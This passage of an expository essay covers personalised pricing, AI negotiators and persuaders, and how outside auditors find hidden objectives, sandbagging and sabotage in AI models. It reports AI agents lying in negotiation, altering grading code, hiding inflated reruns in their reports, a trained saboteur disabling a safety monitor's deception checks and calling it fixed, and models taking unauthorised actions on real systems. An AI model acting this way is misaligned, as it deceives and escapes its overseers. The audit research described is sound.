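Like the duopolist who could see its rival's output, the seller would earn more without the information but can't credibly promise to ignore it.

In *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2005), Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian model a seller who can use past purchases to tell high-value buyers from low-value ones. Basing prices on those purchases is not profitable when buyers expect it. It can be profitable if enough buyers fail to look ahead, or if hiding from the seller costs them too much. It can also be profitable if the seller uses the history to give returning customers a better service, because buyers then have a reason to let the seller recognise them.

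In the example above, let m be the share of high-value buyers who are unaware of the seller's records. If the seller starts at 10, these buyers pay 10 twice, which brings in 10m. Everyone else waits and pays 4, which brings in 4 − 2m. The total is 4 + 8m. The seller could earn 10 without records, so records raise its revenue only if m is above three quarters.

### Hidden scores and disclosure laws

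Many buyers know that companies score them but can't see their scores. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2020), Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas study a consumer who deals with a series of firms, each of which sets its price from a score that summarises her past purchases. A consumer who understands this buys less to lower her score, which lowers average prices. Consumers whose average willingness to pay is high can therefore gain from data collection, as the high-value buyers did in the two-period sale.

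If only the firms can see the score, however, consumers respond less to price, so firms charge more on average and consumers are worse off. They sometimes do worse than naive consumers who don't realise that their purchases affect later prices. In this model, people need to know what their record contains as well as that it exists.

Disclosure laws have mostly required companies to reveal that a record exists. Since May 2022, European Union rules have required online traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, requires this notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued in court that the notice violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal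 judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month.

In the two-period sale, a notice like New York's could move buyers from the second row of the table to the third. The seller would lose 3 and each high-value buyer would gain 6, provided that buyers saw the notice before their first purchase and understood that buying would raise later prices. But a shopper cannot learn from the notice what her data suggest about her or how much they changed the price. Her position is therefore similar to that of Bonatti and Cisternas's consumer with a hidden score, unless she uses a separate legal right to see her file.

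### Language models that know what the other side wants

A pricing rule can exploit a record mechanically, but an AI agent in a negotiation has to decide how to use what it knows over several rounds of offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether language models can do this.

In their experiment, two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it, drawn at random in every trial. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, to one of them or to both, and ran 100 trials of each version. They scored results from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

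| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the buyer's priorities did not help the seller. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The buyer's result rose by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The buyer gained almost nothing from knowing the seller's priorities. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined result rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, so the information helped them find better deals overall.

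Cosentino and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. The sellers then tended to offer buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options on a feature such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

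The researchers also had both agents write down a trade before each offer, naming one thing to give and one to ask for. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of trials that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. A proposed trade could look sensible but not fit the other side's proposal or the agent's own next step.

### Why the uninformed side did better

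Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots*, found a stronger version of this effect in a simpler setting. A buyer and a seller haggled over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and the buyer's maximum was always higher. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played both buyer and seller in 80 trials per condition.

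With all five models, when only one side knew both limits, the other side took between 58% and 70% of the gains from the trade. Game theory predicts that the informed side should take most of the gains. Compared with trials in which neither side knew the other's limit, learning the buyer's limit cut the seller's share by 15 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, and learning the seller's limit cut the buyer's share by 6 to 21 points.

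The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $2.00 and the buyer's is $2.40. An uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it might open at $1.60. The informed seller knows there are only 40 cents to divide, so it asks for only $2.30. If both conceded at the same rate, they would meet at $1.95, which the seller can't accept, so the deal is likely to close just above $2.00, with most of the gain going to the buyer. In the experiment, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time. Informed agents made more modest opening offers and conceded more, although a person with the same information could refuse to move.

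The informed agents also did not benefit from misleading the other side, although they tried. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another language model rate the agents' honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 4 meant fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. Informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3. In one trial, a seller that could accept as little as $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

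Training may remove this weakness. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its bargaining profit, it got better deals and became less honest. Training the buyer and seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced the total gains from trade. An operator that trains its agent for profit may therefore get a much tougher negotiator than these tests of general-purpose models suggest.

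Models can already use information about an opponent when the right response takes only one step. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied repeated hide-and-seek, which has the same payoffs as matching pennies. When they told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed about its next move, the rate at which it chose the best available move rose from 67% to 96%, across 54 decisions. GPT-5.4 was worse at inferring the opponent's beliefs from the history of play, and asking it to write them down did not reliably improve its predictions. Negotiation requires more planning than hide-and-seek, where a correct prediction almost determines the best reply, because an agent that knows what the other side wants must still work out what to demand in return.

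Other features of an agent may matter more than what it knows. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, in which the buyer had private information about demand. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, although the buyer's informational advantage was the same in each case. Instructions about how patient each agent should be had an even larger effect, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in shares.

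All of these tests pitted AI agents against other programs, and the information was usually a list of preferences or a price limit rather than a record of behaviour. They may not show how an informed agent would do against a person. But they suggest that a business gains little by giving a general-purpose model a customer's file and telling it to bargain. It can gain more reliably by setting the rule itself, for instance by offering a refund only to customers whose files show that they persist.

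### An intermediary that hears from both sides

People often hide information in negotiations because the other side could use it against them. Someone who needs to buy a web domain before a product launch will keep the deadline quiet, since the seller could hold out for a higher price. Keeping it quiet can hurt both sides, for example if the seller would also prefer to close quickly.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a way round this with 344 people, who negotiated the sale of a domain in pairs. Half the pairs, the control group, kept whatever deal they reached. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately about their interests and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. The procedure relies on the interviews coming after the price is settled. The buyer can then reveal her deadline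 without weakening her position, because she can always keep the original deal.

Both sides accepted the new proposal 87% of the time. Participants who had used the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which people's own agreements almost never contained. Older software that offered a second look at a deal was much less successful. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

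The control group had no chance to revise its deals, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the language model from the benefit of a second round. Participants also knew they were not competing for their bonuses, which may have made them more willing to talk. Still, the results show that private information can benefit both sides if the party that holds it works for neither. The customer disputing a phone charge has no such intermediary, because the company runs the agent that holds her file.

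### Personal data in debates

An AI system can also use a person's record to change her mind. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by having 900 people each briefly debate a social or political question online, against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants reported how far they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

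When GPT-4 had personal data about a participant, the odds that the participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no data. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and not statistically significant. The same data did not make human debaters significantly more persuasive.

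The 81% figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Isolating the value of the record requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without it. A significant result in one case and a non-significant result in the other are not enough to show that the record made a difference.

A much larger set of experiments did make this comparison. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the conversation changed people's attitudes by less than one extra percentage point on average. Instructions on how to persuade and additional training for persuasiveness did much more, increasing the persuasive effect by up to 27% and 51% respectively. The methods that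 made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

One of the training methods used a population record. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations in which they had measured how far people changed their minds, so that it could predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. A system built this way doesn't need a record of the person it is talking to, so a rule that limited only the use of individual records would leave it with most of its persuasive power.

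## What can auditors learn from outputs alone, and what do transcripts and internals add?

The researchers who ran the persuasion experiments chose each model's instructions and had a record of every conversation. An outside auditor usually has much less access. Unless the law requires more, the auditor sees only what the developer and the deployer agree to show.

### Faults that each kind of access can show

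*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access only lets the auditor query the system. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access opens up the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output), and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

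Suppose a regulator suspects that the phone company's billing agent treats customers who write poor English worse than others. With black-box access, the regulator can test this without knowing how the agent works, by submitting 400 disputes in fluent English and the same 400 in broken English. If the agent refunds 50% of the first set and 40% of the second, the gap is almost three times its standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

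This method would probably miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of including it, and the regulator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that cause failures instead of relying on random tests. Further training can also bring out harmful capabilities that the model does not normally display.

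Even complete access to the model would not reveal that the phone company had instructed it to refuse every first request. That instruction is in the deployer's settings, so the auditor needs outside-the-box access from the deployer as well as white-box access from the developer. Documents can also show that a company's own tests found a fault before release. They are less useful for finding faults that nobody noticed, and they may describe an earlier version of the system.

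Outside evaluators often depend on such information from developers. When METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it did not consider its own measurements robust. It still concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models.

### How much access does an auditor need?

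Outside audits of leading proprietary systems had mostly been black-box when Casper and colleagues reviewed them in early 2024. They argue that black-box access is not enough. A system accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, so if a filter blocks harmful answers, they can't tell how the model would behave without it. The choice of questions can bias the results, and a developer that knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box methods also often give unreliable explanations of why a system made a decision.

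Companies worry that deeper access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, work in a secure room, or accept legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. In 2021, Google argued to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

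Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that an output obtained from a system is definitely the system's own behaviour, while evidence from code or data is less conclusive. In the billing example, training data with few examples of broken English would give the regulator reason for suspicion, but the lower refund rate shows that customers are treated differently.

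Black-box audits also have practical advantages. They don't require a company to open its proprietary technology, and they cost less than deeper inspection, so auditors can repeat them often. The same test works on systems of different designs and remains usable after a developer retrains its model. Auditors can run it before release and include situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot tell from outputs what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

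Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much more access an auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the billing agent treats both groups alike, and sets an acceptable risk of rejecting it wrongly. The auditor then needs enough access to gather the evidence the test requires. Like a legal presumption, the starting presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If the regulator could submit only 50 disputes of each kind, a 10-point gap would be about one standard error, which would be weak evidence. The company would pass under a presumption of equal treatment, but the same result would not be enough to clear it if it had to prove equal treatment.

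Both papers accept that black-box access is useful but sometimes insufficient, and they differ mainly on how often auditors should go further. Cen and Alur think access to a developer's whole training process is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to the details of every system. Their argument is strongest when the auditor wants to know how a system usually behaves, as in the refund test, and Casper and colleagues' is strongest when the auditor wants to rule out rare failures or explain a fault.

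### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure the value of different kinds of access with an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a known fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed to get high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. They trained it to keep this objective secret. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

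Four results are too few to show how much any particular tool or kind of access helped. The teams could not play again once they knew the answer, and recruiting enough skilled auditors for a larger trial would have been close to impossible.

In 2025, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's activations. In one run, an agent used these tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Single agents found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. They tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

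The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. This supports Casper and colleagues, since interpretability tools require white-box access and searching the training data requires outside-the-box access. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the results may not apply to other models. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are an imperfect guide to what would help a human auditor.

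*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, which used models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

### Fifty-six models with known faults

AuditBench tests auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered users, one subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to their behaviours, which produced 56 models in total.

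The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of tested model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
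|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Answers that the agent starts and the model continues, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the model, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain text that the model continues, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts and collect the answers. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with chat alone. The gain therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text but had to write the prompts itself, it never tried the technique.

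White-box tools raised auditing success on some models but lowered it on others. On the group that was easiest to audit, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% with the five tools. On models with the more effective training against confessing, it fell by almost four percentage points. The worst tool was honesty steering, which changes a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. Steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

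The best tool depended on the fault. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one of these models. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into recognisable concepts, it succeeded in 8 runs, because concepts related to AI regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. With the best black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

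For the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, having the model write the user's side of the conversation helped the agent detect the favouritism, but white-box tools did not. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model. An ordinary chat would reveal this behaviour only if the auditor happened to claim to work at Anthropic.

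A tool can also produce the right evidence without the auditor recognising it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was better than other interpretability tools at extracting information that models had learned to conceal. But in AuditBench, the agent did better with this tool than with chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. When a model was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder identified concepts related to the format of such problems. The agent responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

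AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that auditors can do without white-box access. A more capable auditor might make better use of noisy evidence, and even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. The scoring was also generous, since a real auditor could not make nine false accusations for each correct one. The successful black-box tools required more control than an ordinary chat window gives. An auditor limited to the finished product, like the phone customer, may not be able to have the model write the user's messages or continue plain text.

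The planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves clear traces in a model's activations. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), a white-box method ranked the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, first in all six test runs. But the method compared ordinary transcripts with ones in which the model was pursuing the objective, so the auditors already knew where to look. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

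### What averages can hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that the result of an audit can depend on whether the auditor can read individual test transcripts or only a summary. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote summary reports. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

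The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's checks for deception and other dangerous behaviour, then reported that the problem was fixed.

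Averages can hide this. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and all the others score 2, the average is 2.08, barely different from that of a model with no serious misbehaviour. The benign models in the experiment also behaved erratically, which made the differences in the averages even harder to see.

The task was easier than a real audit might be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The researchers leave for future work the study of models that hide their aims or recognise tests.

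### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Transcripts are also useful when nobody suspects the model of wrongdoing, because the test itself may be faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes three ways a score can mislead. The score may not reflect the agent's ability (internal validity), the ability may be real but not carry over to actual use (external validity), or the agent may do something dangerous while getting a good score.

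Their examples of the first problem include scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Agents have inflated their scores by finding the answers to cybersecurity exercises on blogs, copying bug fixes from a project's later history and altering the code that grades them. A scoring bug caused one test to understate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and another test understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. In a cybersecurity test, researchers raised an agent's performance by 10% just by installing software packages it needed.

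The most detailed case is a test of customer service agents for an airline, τ-bench Airline. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual reliability score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would complete a task five times in a row. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the score for the task is

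C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten gets 126/252, or 50%.

Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where more capable agents did worse. They then had two language models judge whether the failed runs deserved to fail, and checked each task themselves. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, such as a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin that changed only the price.

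Excluding these 25 tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure had understated reliability on the sound tasks by nearly half. The two averages imply that the models scored only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so half of the test measured almost nothing about their reliability. The corrected score may be slightly too high, because the search concentrated on failures and would have missed tasks that the models passed when they should have failed.

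The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same reliability score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A business choosing between them would want to know this, and a customer could learn from the same transcripts that pressing the agent can work.

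Kirgis and colleagues argue that fixing faulty tests is not enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut that agents will find. They also reject the view that only results matter, because a test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depended on a lucky shortcut is a poor guide to that.

A more difficult objection is that reading thousands of logs requires AI judges, which make mistakes. The two judges in the airline study found 92% and 96% of the tasks the researchers considered faulty. But the researchers found no fault with about a third of the tasks one judge flagged and a quarter of those the other flagged. People also disagree with each other, and an earlier review by a team at Amazon matched the researchers' verdicts on 41 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that imperfect judges are still useful, because recognising a specific behaviour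 in a log is much easier than completing the task, and reading logs costs less than running more tests.

### When a model reports on its own work

Someone who reads only an AI research agent's written report depends on the agent's account of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which such accounts were misleading. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

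Both models reported results inflated by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If the scores of such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention its reruns in its report at all.

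On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for the method's slower training and excluded the improper part. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The reports also described the methods as new and barely acknowledged earlier work, although the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got a better score on the same task, but the human method was probably in its training data. The model's report never mentioned that method, but the transcript showed that it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye concluded that most of its score came from memory.

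An auditor could have discovered some of this without transcripts, by repeating the experiments and comparing the methods with published work. That would have been slow and expensive, and it would not have revealed that the models knew their results were inflated. Even so, Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

### Anthropic's review of its own records

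Sometimes the company under scrutiny holds nearly all the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet.

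The first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. The outside investigation therefore helped correct the company's account before METR had reported anything.

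Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests and training. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it depends on the initial scan having flagged the right transcripts and on Claude having judged them correctly. Anthropic's own tests give some reason for caution about Claude's judgements. One type of monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

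The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

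Several tests led to the new explanation. In the most serious case, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the same model, Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from the point of the edit. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped when told unambiguously that the target was real.

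The transcript therefore recorded the model's actions well but did not reliably show its reasons. White-box methods added relatively little in this case, providing only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

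The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious incident, so anyone can compare the company's description of that run with the record. Outsiders could not repeat the search of 481 million transcripts or examine the model's activations. METR's agreement gave it much broader access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended.

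Anthropic's audits before release gave it no warning of misbehaviour this serious, because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Outside testers may try situations that a developer has not considered, and they have their own records of the results. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and it found, without relying on Anthropic's search, that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online.

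## What happens when the tested side can study its testers?

Outside testers keep records of what a model did, but the developer usually has a copy. When a tester queries a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and can store it with the answer. The tester could try to pass for a customer by using an ordinary account. Official auditors often can't do this, because regulators generally have to notify a company before they audit it, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

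Developers may also collect published tests from the web with the rest of their training data, whether or not they mean to. Published answers can end up in training data too, and GPT-6 Astra probably got most of its score on Epoch AI's research task from one it had memorised.

Repeated red-teaming also shows the developer which topics testers care about, how they phrase their questions and what they count as a failure. The developer can then prepare for the next round without seeing the new questions. A model can also judge whether it is being tested, as Claude did during the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

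### How a 10% failure rate becomes 2%

Suppose a system fails 10% of ordinary cases but none that resemble known tests. If 80% of an audit's questions resemble known tests, the audit will find a failure rate of

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 10% = 2%

This can happen without anyone cheating. The developer may have repaired every fault that earlier testers reported and may overestimate how widely the repairs work. The repairs to KataGo, for example, worked mainly against the attacks it had trained on.

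An auditor who knows which questions are new can report on those alone. In an audit of 1,000 questions, 200 would be new and about 20 of those would produce failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 10% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. But the information needed to identify new questions is mostly in the developer's logs and training data, so the auditor may have to guess.

Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan shows how a company can deliberately use testers' queries. According to a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents and reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised in 2024 that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library to judge how well it was tackling scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the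 ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually, the searches went four days without finding any. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

Meta's spokesman said this wasn't misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Those ads were indeed gone, but regulators could no longer tell from their searches how common scams were among the ads their keywords missed.

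### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, should be hard to prepare for because its users write the questions. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the usual rating scale, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over its opponent should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

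*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to users less often than proprietary ones.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that developers could test several versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories.

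Developers also differed in how many of the users' prompts they received. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model gets, while one that relies on another company's servers may have to ask the site for a 20% share. The site also chose some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, but Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

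Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

### How much did the extra access raise scores?

To measure the benefit of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. A developer that can withhold the lower score benefits from this chance variation. With margins of that size, the better of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points above its true level, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

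Real differences between variants can add to this. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. They also simulated the effect of private testing, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

The researchers also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the models had learned to do well on this kind of prompt without improving more broadly.

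LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulated gain depended on a spread of model quality that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and the Arena's.

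On access, LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% sum of the researchers' two figures for open models.

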